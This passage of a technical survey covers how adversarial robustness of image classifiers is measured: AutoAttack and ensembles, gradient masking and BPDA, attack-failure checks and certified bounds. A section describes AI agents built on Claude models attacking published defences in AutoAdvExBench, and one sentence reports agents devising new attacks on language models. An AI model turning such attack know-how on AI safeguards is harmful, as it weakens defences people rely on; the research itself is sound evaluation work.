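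The frontier contains only the attacks in the pool, all of which use gradients, so an index of 99.57% doesn't mean that the curve is within half a percent of the true one. The ensembles also draw on the same runs that define the frontier, which makes 100% easier to reach. These limitations matter less when comparing the ensembles with AutoAttack on a given network, because both indices then have the same denominator. The attack with the smaller area under its curve ranks higher, and the pool affects the ranking only through $\varepsilon_{\min}$.

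A bigger problem is how AutoAttack's curve was measured. AutoAttack gives one accuracy per budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. If accuracy is 60% at 8 levels and 50% at 10, the area between these budgets could be from 100 to 120 in units of percent times levels, and the straight line gives 110. Nine of the ten budgets are percentiles of the frontier's distances. If these are evenly spaced, the total error could in theory reach about 5% of the area assigned to an attack that never succeeds. Real curves are fairly smooth, so the actual error is probably much smaller. But the average lead under ℓ∞ is only 0.34 points, and a few individual leads are under 0.2. Computing the ensembles' index from the same ten budgets would have removed the doubt. The average lead of 2.4 points under ℓ2 is safer, and direct measurements at the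 standard budget support it. At that budget, the largest ensemble left accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did on average, and 4.8 points lower on one ImageNet network.

The same check gives a different result for ℓ∞. Of the five networks on which the ensemble "matched or beat" AutoAttack at the standard budget, it tied on four and won on one. AutoAttack was stronger on the other eight, including all five ImageNet networks, by up to 0.9 points. Scionis and colleagues point out that this comparison favours AutoAttack, because they optimised their ensembles for whole curves. For the same reason, comparing whole curves favours the ensembles.

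Nine of the 13 held-out networks come from the same paper or code library as a network in the training set. The results therefore show that an allocation transfers among adversarially trained networks, but are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of defence.

Whether AutoAttack or the minimum-norm ensemble needs fewer queries depends on how many perturbation budgets the evaluator tests. For a single budget, AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the held-out networks, depending on the network and norm, so the 12,000-query ensemble always used more. AutoAttack skips images it has already broken, but a minimum-norm ensemble can't, because a later attack may still find a smaller perturbation. However, a single run of the ensemble gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

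An evaluator who wants the curve or an ℓ2 result has reason to switch from AutoAttack, but there is little reason to switch for the standard ℓ∞ budget alone. At that budget, the smallest ensemble left 67.9% accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack left 67.8% with 6,687. However, about half of AutoAttack's queries went to Square, and without those it would have used about 3,300.

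### Fixed allocations and searches for each network

AutoAE and the minimum-norm ensembles fix their allocation before evaluating a new network. Every network therefore gets the same test, and the ensemble is constructed once and reused for all later evaluations. But the allocation stays the same even if one attack is useless on a particular network and another is unusually effective.

Yao and colleagues' tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches for a new sequence of three attacks for each network. Despite the similar name, it is a different method from the A³ attack that discards images by their loss. The tool chooses each attack by its results on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The candidates vary in algorithm, loss and settings, and the tool can also replace or remove parts of the network that obstruct the gradient.

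To limit computation, the tool tests 64 candidate attacks on 100 images and keeps the best 16. It tests those on 200 images and keeps the best four, then tests these on 400 and keeps the best one. That makes 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 if every candidate ran on a full test set of 10,000. The tool chooses new settings using a statistical model of the earlier trials, and a time limit of 0.5 to 3 seconds per image rules out slow attacks.

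On ten of 24 defences, the resulting attacks left accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 points lower than AutoAttack did. Most of these defences were unusual, such as ones that add randomness or reject suspicious inputs. On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the two methods left accuracy within 0.08 points of each other. Running the finished attacks on those five took 1,453 minutes, compared with 3,437 for AutoAttack, but finding the attacks took another 3,282 minutes, so the adaptive method took 38% longer overall.

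A fixed ensemble is therefore the better use of a small budget on an ordinary adversarially trained network, while searching is worthwhile when the defence is unfamiliar. *WMAttack* (2026) combines the two approaches for agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. It starts with attack settings that worked on similar agents, then uses the results of each round, including how much of the budget the trials used, to choose which settings to try next.

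## When an attack misses the weakness

Every efficient attack described so far saves steps by making better use of gradients. If a defence makes the gradients useless, the robustness estimate stays too high no matter how carefully the evaluator chooses the starting points, the loss and the number of steps. Someone then has to find out why the attack fails and build a different one.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

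Researchers use "adaptive attack" to mean two things. A self-adjusting attack changes its own settings based on its results so far. For example, APGD can halve its step size, and A³ learns starting directions from earlier successes. A defence-specific attack is designed by someone who has studied how a particular defence works. In papers about broken defences, "adaptive" almost always means defence-specific.

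A defence that rounds colours shows why one can't replace the other. Suppose it rounds each colour value *v* to the nearest multiple of 16 and passes the result, *Q(v)*, to the network. Take a single value that starts at 100, a budget of 8 levels and the margin

$$m = \frac{106 - Q(v)}{10}$$

At *v* = 100 the rounded value is 96 and the margin is 1. From *v* = 104 upwards the rounded value is 112 and the margin is −0.6, so there are adversarial examples well inside the budget. But moving *v* from 100 to 101 leaves the rounded value at 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move.

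Attacks that adjust themselves also fail here. APGD halves its step size when the loss stalls, but it still doesn't move because the gradient is zero. ODI and ADI compute their starting directions from gradients of the logits, which are also zero. Changing the loss or target class only changes a number that is then multiplied by zero. Uniform noise would have a one-in-four chance of putting this one value at 104 or above, but a real image has 3,072 values, and random shifts in them mostly cancel out.

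Someone who reads the code of the defence will see that *Q(v)* never differs from *v* by more than 8 levels. Over larger distances, then, rounding behaves roughly like leaving the value alone, which has a derivative of 1. The attack can keep the real rounding in the forward pass and use 1 as its derivative in the backward pass. This trick is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. With a step size of 2, it works like this:

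| Step | Value | Rounded value | Margin | True gradient of the margin | Substitute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 102 | 96 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 104 | 112 | −0.6 | | |

The adversarial example at step 2 is genuine, because the forward pass used the real defence.

The best substitute depends on the defence. Yao and colleagues compared three: the identity, which treats the step as if it did nothing, a single convolution layer, and a small two-layer network. They trained the last two to imitate the step. These are the accuracies left by 50 iterations of APGD with cross-entropy:

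| Defence | Identity | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 18.5% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| JPEG compression | 9.6% | 10.3% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression on an adversarially trained network | 70.5% | 70.8% | 74.1% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of on-off bits, which is too different from the original value for the identity to work well as a substitute. The identity worked best for JPEG, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the trained substitutes overfitted. An evaluator who always used the same substitute would have misjudged one of the two defences.

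Attacking MeanSparse, the inserted operation that misled AutoAttack at the top of RobustBench, required a smooth substitute made for that operation. Croce and colleagues invite defence-specific evaluations for this reason, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. In practice, evaluators often have to use AutoAttack instead. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) refers to a well-known checklist that includes using defence-specific attacks, using a variety of attacks and checking that they have converged, and describes AutoAttack as the popular response to it. AutoAttack provides variety and helps with convergence, but it can't supply a defence-specific attack because it uses the same four attacks on every network.

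### How gradients come to mislead

Rounding is the simplest cause of gradient masking. Very large logits have the same effect on cross-entropy, whose gradient then rounds to zero.

Randomness can also make an attack miss the weakness. If a defence adds noise, each run gives a different gradient. Suppose the true gradient for one colour value is a tenth as large as the typical random variation between runs, and that the variation follows a normal distribution. The gradient from one run then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 67%, and averaging 50 raises it to 76%, but each PGD step then requires 50 backward passes.

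Long computations can also spoil a gradient. Some defences process the image through many stages before classifying it, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the stages together. Over 100 stages, the gradient shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size if each stage reduces it by 10%, and grows almost 14,000-fold if each stage enlarges it by 10%.

A network can mask gradients unintentionally, without any added component, if training leaves the loss with many low peaks near the test images. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods with its own testing software, reports a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. It also describes work by Guo and colleagues on imbalanced gradients, where one term of the attack's loss has a much larger gradient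 than the other and so determines the attack's direction alone. An attack that separates the two terms was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### The warning signs at 52.77%

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the Regularization network's accuracy fell from a claimed 77.68% to 52.77% under PGD and to 0.89% under A³. An evaluator who stopped after PGD would have lowered the claimed accuracy by about 25 points but still wrongly counted more than half of the test set as robust.

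The network is probably the one from *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020). For each training image, Jin and Rinard chose two opposite corners of the allowed region at random and penalised differences in the network's outputs and patterns of active units between them. This takes much less computation than adversarial training because it needs no attack. But random corners, like uniform noise, hardly change the logits. If all the gradient entries have the same size, the typical shift is only 1/55 of the shift at the worst corner, since $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. A network can therefore be very stable at random corners and still fail badly at the worst one.

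In the first version of their paper, Jin and Rinard reported about 70% accuracy under PGD with ten restarts of 200 steps. If this was the same network, those 2,000 steps in total made it look much more robust than Liu and colleagues' 100 steps did. Liu and colleagues used the margin as the loss and a shrinking step size, which probably mattered more than the number of steps. In the revised paper, Jin and Rinard report 40.54% under PGD and 36.90% under AutoAttack, evidently for a newly trained network.

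The clearest warning at 52.77% would have come from a second attack of similar cost and different design. PGD and ODI each had 100 iterations per image, divided into four restarts. On 30 of the 35 CIFAR-10 networks, switching from PGD to ODI lowered accuracy by about two points or less, and A³ then lowered it by about another point at most. These are the other five:

| Network | PGD | ODI | A³ | Fall from PGD to ODI | Further fall to A³ |
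|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 47.78% | 42.42% | 41.27% | 5.36 | 1.15 |
| Feature Scatter | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.31% | 11.72 | 6.60 |
| Sensible | 56.04% | 43.15% | 34.00% | 12.89 | 9.15 |
| Interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.21% | 17.37 | 13.14 |
| Regularization | 52.77% | 19.73% | 0.89% | 33.04 | 18.84 |

The more a network's accuracy under attack dropped from PGD to ODI, the more it dropped again from ODI to A³. On these networks, a large gap between the two low-compute attacks was a good sign that a stronger attack would lower the accuracy further.

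Ordinary accuracy was a weaker warning sign, available before any second attack. Four of the five networks classify between 89.98% and 91.51% of unperturbed images correctly. The highest figure among the other networks in the comparison that had no additional training data is 88.70%. Robust training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so a network that seems to avoid this loss deserves a closer look. This check would have missed the fifth network, MMA, which has an ordinary accuracy of 84.36%.

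An evaluator who had reached 19.73% would have had another reason to continue, because the estimate was still falling quickly. In a separate experiment, ODI with about twice as many steps left only 9.99%. A³ needed 1.09 million backward passes on this network, or 109 per test image, which is close to the 100 steps PGD had for each image, so computation was not the obstacle either. A³ also used only gradients, which were good enough to break nearly every image when the attack had better starting points and made more attempts on the images that remained.

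Agreement between two attacks is reassuring only if they differ in the part that fails. On the network where APGD with cross-entropy loss left 79.67% accuracy, Liu and colleagues' runs of PGD and ODI, both using the margin loss, left 40.26% and 40.23%. If both had used cross-entropy, they might well have agreed on a figure near 80%, because changing the starting point doesn't fix a loss whose gradient is zero.

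### Defences that people broke by hand

Before automated tools, the main evidence about masking came from researchers who attacked published defences one at a time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced BPDA and used it and related methods against defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Talluri reports that seven were broken, while Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count eight.

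Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all 13 defences they studied. Yao and colleagues point out that each defence had come with an attack designed for it, and that all of these attacks proved too weak. Testing a defence with an attack designed for it therefore doesn't guarantee finding the weakness, particularly when the defence's inventors design the attack. Tramèr and colleagues needed nine different loss functions for the 13 defences, so a single improved loss would not have been enough.

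Other groups have broken nine or ten defences at a time. AutoAdvExBench puts the total above thirty, counting only peer-reviewed defences. This total shows that many evaluations have failed, but it can't give a failure rate, because researchers choose defences they expect to break.

### Searching for a defence-specific attack

Much of this manual work uses the same few tricks, and Yao and colleagues built them into their search tool. Before it chooses attacks and losses, the tool tries to make the network easier to attack. It tests BPDA wherever a substitute could go, then tests removing each layer whose input and output have the same size. It uses the altered network only to produce candidate images and checks each candidate on the original network, so its successes are valid.

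In one of the 24 test cases, Yao and colleagues added JPEG compression and a "reverse sigmoid" layer, which obscures gradients, to a network with about 5% robust accuracy. They extended AutoAttack with BPDA so that it could run, but it still left robust accuracy at 15.27%. The search tool removed the reverse sigmoid layer and brought robust accuracy down to 5.24%, so the additions had provided almost no protection.

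For three other defences, Yao and colleagues compared the search with attacks that people had designed:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Search | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that rejects uncertain inputs | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector of adversarial images | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

The hand-made attacks were stronger in all three cases, but when the search could combine eight attacks instead of three, it reached 26.87% and beat the first of them. In the second case, Yao and colleagues had removed the successful method from the tool to see whether it could find another. The third defence rejects images on which the network is too confident. A relatively weak version of PGD did best among the tool's attacks because it moved images just past the decision boundary, while stronger attacks made the network overconfident, so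 the defence rejected their images.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps when the ranking of the activations changes. In a test of this defence with perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under the attack found by the search, close enough that an evaluator might have trusted both figures. When Yao and colleagues raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack, the search brought robust accuracy down to 17.70%, which showed that both earlier estimates were more than 45 percentage points too high. The search and the final attack together took 3,828 minutes, 24 times as long as AutoAttack.

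Yao and colleagues expect people to keep inventing new kinds of attack, because the tool can only combine methods people have given it. On the five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, every attack it found was a variation of APGD.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification combines two causes of gradient masking. The defence adds random noise to an image, and a generative model then removes the noise over many small steps, which should also remove the adversarial perturbation. The classifier then processes the purified image. An attacker has to compute a gradient through all the denoising steps, and that gradient changes with the noise.

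Early evaluations of purification defences used approximate gradients and few random draws. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that the robustness of these defences collapses when the attack uses correct gradients and proper sampling. A majority vote over several purified copies of the image did not prevent this. DiffHammer, a separate study, reached the same conclusion for several purification methods.

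Testing each adversarial image only once can also overstate the robustness of a randomised defence. If an image fools the defence on 40% of runs, a single test will miss the failure 60% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will fool the defence at least once with probability $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. Whether this counts as a success depends on the threat model, so evaluators should state how many attempts the attacker has. Talluri recommends at least 50 random draws.

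### AI agents that write attacks

Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether an AI agent can carry out a whole attack, from reading a defence's code to producing adversarial examples. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a course on evaluating robustness.

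An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It breaks the defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the ordinary accuracy. A truly robust network's accuracy can't fall that far, so an agent probably can't break 100% of the defences. For example, the top network on RobustBench would have to drop below 46.84%, but the best attacks leave it above 73%.

In the first version of the study, the best agent on real defences broke 11 of the 51. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025. The agents worked through four stages, and the table shows where the best agent failed.

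| Stage | Defences completed | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and obtain its output | 31 | 20 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 | 9 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 | 9 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 | 2 |

In half of the 40 failures, the agent couldn't attack the defence because it couldn't get it to run in a usable form. Old software was a large part of the problem. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Excluding those, this agent broke 11 out of 35, or 31%.

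The 11 failures in the last two stages are cases of gradient masking. The agent had a gradient, but following it did not lead to adversarial examples, and the agent never found the right repair. In one case, it replaced the derivative of a complicated operation with that of a sum of the pixels. This looks like BPDA, but the substitute is unrelated to what the operation does. Giving agents the paper that described a defence didn't help, nor did giving them a published attack on it.

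The simplified defences were much easier to break. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24, but only 6 of the 51 real ones. The agents could evidently carry out a standard attack once the code was clear. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in fees, depending on the model, which is far less than the cost of a researcher's time.

The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. For the simplified defences, the figures were 79% and 87%. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised their own algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The 2025 results for image defences are therefore probably well below what current agents could achieve.

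An adversarial example found by an agent is as easy to check as any other, but an agent's failure to find one is particularly hard to interpret. The defence may be robust, it may mask gradients, or the agent may have been unable to install an old library.

### Testing the attack itself

An evaluator can also test whether an attack is working without knowing what a better attack would look like. Most of these tests can prove that something is wrong, but none can show that the attack has found every weakness.

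#### Very large budgets

If the budget is large enough to turn every image solid grey, a working attack must reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. This test would show that plain PGD fails against the rounding defence when it starts from the original image, because the gradient there is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged however large the budget is.

Checking that accuracy falls to zero at a large budget doesn't catch attacks that fail only at small budgets. Evaluators usually set PGD's step size in proportion to ε. With steps of ε/4, a budget of 8 levels gives steps of 2, and PGD can get stuck on a peak in the loss that is a few levels wide. A budget of 128 levels gives steps of 32, which jump over the same peak. A larger budget also allows far more adversarial examples, so even a poor search direction may lead to one. Accuracy can then fall to zero as it should, even though the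 estimate at 8 levels is much too high.

#### Attacks without gradients

A gradient attack uses more information than one that relies only on the network's scores, so it should do better. When it does worse, the network's gradients are probably misleading. Square, which uses only scores, exposed this gradient masking on one of the networks that Melis and colleagues tested. In the k-winners-take-all case, the hand-made attack that succeeded was NES, which estimates a direction from the scores at many nearby points.

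When a gradient attack beats Square, as it normally does, that is only weak evidence that the gradient attack is working well. On one network in Croce and Hein's evaluation, APGD with cross-entropy beat Square but still left robust accuracy almost 30 points higher than the complete AutoAttack did. Square relies on random search, which is weak enough in thousands of dimensions to lose even to an attack that follows badly misleading gradients.

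#### Convergence

An attack that runs out of steps while its loss is still rising needs more steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the first-order stationarity condition, or FOSC, estimates how much the loss could still rise if the network were linear around the current point:

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| - \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for colour value *i*, and $\delta_i$ is the current change to that value. For a single value with a budget of 8 levels and a gradient of 0.1, FOSC is 0.3 when the value has moved up 5 levels and zero when it has moved up 8.

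A large FOSC means that the attack stopped too early. But FOSC is zero wherever the gradient is zero. This includes every low peak inside the budget and every flat stretch of the rounding defence, where an attack could pass the test without ever moving.

Talluri's software uses FOSC to screen networks for gradient masking before a computationally intensive attack. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask gradients, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked networks it missed. The software also ranks networks by how well their internal features separate the classes, which takes about a thirtieth of the time. This ranking has a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two rankings put at least 90% of all pairs of networks in the same order. Because AutoAttack is the reference, agreement with it can't reveal networks on which AutoAttack itself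 fails.

A smooth, flattening loss curve during an attack is poor evidence of how robust a network is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared a normally trained version of a small network with two adversarially trained ones on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. The study recorded every step of a 20-step PGD run on 3,000 correctly classified images per version. The adversarially trained versions differed substantially in robust accuracy, but their average loss curves looked alike, and so did the similarity between successive gradients.

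The number of steps before an image broke did separate the versions. This is partly true by construction, because the share of images that never break in such a run is the accuracy left after the attack. Durgule used one small architecture and none of the defences known to mask gradients, so the study leaves open whether loss curves could reveal masking.

#### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned common problems into six automatic checks. They look for the following:

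- gradients that are zero or impossible to compute
- predictions that change from run to run on the same image
- a run that passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image
- a loss that was still improving when the run ended
- an attack that succeeds on a substitute network but not on the real one
- an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation

If the gradients are zero, the attack needs a substitute such as BPDA. If the predictions are unstable, it should average over several runs. If the loss is still improving, it needs more steps or a different step size. On the rounding defence, checking for zero gradients would reveal the problem after one backward pass.

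The checks are weakest when an attack converges normally but to the wrong point. PGD may have usable gradients, stable predictions and a loss that levels off at a low local maximum, and still miss an adversarial example elsewhere within the perturbation budget. If it also succeeds when the budget is removed, all six checks may miss the failure.

#### A planted weakness

Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a network that is certain to have an adversarial example. The procedure for each image is roughly as follows:

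1. Keep the whole network except its final layer, including any preprocessing that belongs to the defence.
2. Choose random points within the budget around the image, and set at least one of them aside as the planted weakness.
3. Train a new final layer with two classes, so that it gives the planted point one label and the original image and the other points the other label.
4. Run the attack on the modified network and see whether it finds a point with the planted label.

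A correct attack should pass the test, because an adversarial example is known to exist. The evaluator also has to check that random guessing rarely succeeds, since otherwise the test is too easy to reveal a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences that later attacks had broken. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed, while the stronger attacks that broke those defences passed. The test would therefore have shown that most of the original evaluations were too weak before anyone had found a better attack.

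The two original evaluations that passed the test were also wrong, so passing does not guarantee that an evaluation is correct. The planted weakness may be easier to reach than the real one. The test also replaces the network's final layer. If that layer caused the masking, for example by producing very large logits, the modified network no longer has the problem, and an attack can pass the test but still fail on the original network.

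## Certified lower bounds and the remaining gap

An image that survives every attack stays undecided until someone proves that the network's margin is positive on the whole allowed set. With *S(x)* as the set of valid images within ε of *x*, the proof has to show that

$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} m(x') > 0$$

An attack evaluates the margin at particular points, so the lowest value it finds is an upper bound on this minimum. A verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, computes a lower bound on the margin. A positive lower bound proves robustness. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return neither.

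### Interval bounds on two neurons

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the cheapest incomplete method. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose an attacker may change one colour value by *d* levels, with *d* between −8 and +8, and the network has two hidden neurons. Each applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

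$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d + 4) \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) \qquad m = 1 + h_1 - h_2$$

On the original image, *d* = 0 and the margin is 5. Over the whole range, *d* + 4 lies between −4 and 12, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 12, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 8. IBP combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$ and gets a lower bound of 1 + 0 − 8 = −7, so it can't certify the image.

The image is in fact robust, since the true minimum of the margin is 1. $h_1$ is zero only when *d* is −4 or less, and $h_2$ is 8 only when *d* is 8, so no perturbation produces both. IBP does not track that the two neurons share an input. If the constant in the margin were −1 instead of 1, a change of −4 would cause a misclassification, and IBP would return −9. IBP's bound is negative in both cases, so the evaluator cannot use it to determine whether the image is vulnerable.

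A method called CROWN keeps track of the shared input by bounding each neuron with straight lines. On this range, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d)$ is at most $(d+8)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(d+4)$ is at least $(d+4)/2$, so

$$m \ge 1 + \frac{d+4}{2} - \frac{d+8}{2} = -1$$

This bound is much closer to the true minimum but still negative. The slope of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1, and a slope of 0 would have given −7 again. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, improves such slopes by gradient ascent.

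### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can divide the allowed set and bound each part separately. This is branch and bound, the basis of most complete verifiers. In the example, even IBP succeeds after two splits:

| Range of *d* | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to 8 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 8 | −7 | Split |
| −8 to 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 1 | Proved |
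| 0 to 8 | 4 to 12 | 0 to 8 | −3 | Split |
| 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 1 | Proved |
| 4 to 8 | 8 to 12 | 4 to 8 | 1 | Proved |

With linear bounds, the first split is enough. For *d* ≥ 0 both neurons are active, so the network is linear there and the margin is exactly 5.

On large networks, verifiers usually split the problem into cases by whether each neuron is active, because there are too many input values to divide. If *n* neurons can switch on or off within the perturbation budget, there are up to $2^n$ cases, which is more than $10^{15}$ for fifty neurons.

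No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given region is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed adversarial example is easy to check, and it is as hard as any problem in NP because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. For example, let the inputs *A*, *B* and *C* stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "*A* or *B* or not *C*" fails only when *A* and *B* are 0 and *C* is 1. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(C - A - B)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination.

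The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so each input *A* needs a penalty, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2A - 1)$, which is zero only when *A* is exactly 0 or 1. If a network adds up all the penalties, its output can reach zero only if some assignment satisfies every condition. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of 100 networks built this way, half of them from puzzles with a solution. Because the right answers are known in advance, the benchmark can expose errors in the verifiers. Trained networks may be far easier to verify, since NP-completeness concerns only the worst case.

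### Lipschitz bounds

A different kind of proof limits how fast the logits can change. A network has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the image by a Euclidean distance *r* never moves its vector of logits by more than *Lr*. The difference between two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$, so the label can't change within the distance

$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With *L* = 1 and a margin of 0.34, this certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.24. The proof takes one forward pass if *L* is known.

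Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of an ordinary network's layers gives a valid upper bound on the constant of the whole network, but the bound is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each, for example, give 1,024. To avoid this, researchers design layers whose constant is at most 1 and train the network for large margins. A large margin is not evidence of robustness without a known constant, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) shows by comparing the two kinds of network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

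#### CLEVER

CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates a local constant for an ordinary network by sampling. It computes the size of the gradient of $z_y - z_t$ at many random points near the image and records the largest value in each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the region. The score is the logit difference divided by this estimate, and is meant to approximate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the sampling misses a point where the gradient is large, the score can exceed the true distance, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

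Goodfellow objected the same year that an estimated bound can't replace a real one, and that gradient masking makes both CLEVER and attacks overestimate robustness. For example, the defence that rounds colours to multiples of 16 has zero gradient at practically every sampled point, so CLEVER would give an unlimited safe distance, although a shift of 4 levels changes the label.

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) by combining the score with the substitute gradients of BPDA. In the rounding example, the margin is 1 and the substitute gradient has size 0.1, so the repaired score is 10 levels, still two and a half times the true distance. BPDA makes the score usable on more defences, but it does not answer Goodfellow's main objection.

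### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate for almost any network by changing how it classifies. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the result can't change within the ℓ2 radius

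$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate too, because averaging over noise limits how fast the converted probabilities can change.

The evaluator can't compute $p_A$ exactly and has to bound it from samples. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label and the permitted error rate is 0.1%, the evaluator can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius rises to only 1.91. The permitted error rate applies to each image separately, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be expected to be wrong.

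The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which returns the most common prediction over noisy copies of the input, and not the original network. To measure a gap, an evaluator therefore has to attack the smoothed classifier too, because subtracting its certified accuracy from an attack estimate for the original network would compare two different classifiers.

### Measured gaps

Several studies report both numbers for the same network, norm and ε. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains seven-layer networks with CC-Dist and certifies them by branch and bound, with up to 600 seconds per image. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) certifies BRONet-M, a Lipschitz network. It also collects earlier results for networks trained with IBP and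 with SABR, which computes interval bounds only on a small box around an adversarial example.

| Network and dataset | Norm and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Attack estimate | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% | 0.1 |
| SABR, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% | 0.4 |
| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
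| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| CC-Dist, TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 |
| CC-Dist, ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.1% | 76.1% | 69.9% | 6.2 |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | 81.1% | 69.7% | 55.3% | 14.4 |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 81.1% | 62.6% | 40.4% | 22.2 |

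The attack in the CC-Dist and BRONet rows is AutoAttack. On the IBP network, the two methods leave about ten images in 10,000 undecided, so its robust accuracy is known to within about 0.1 percentage points. A small gap doesn't imply a good network, though, and this one mislabels more than half of the test set even without an attack.

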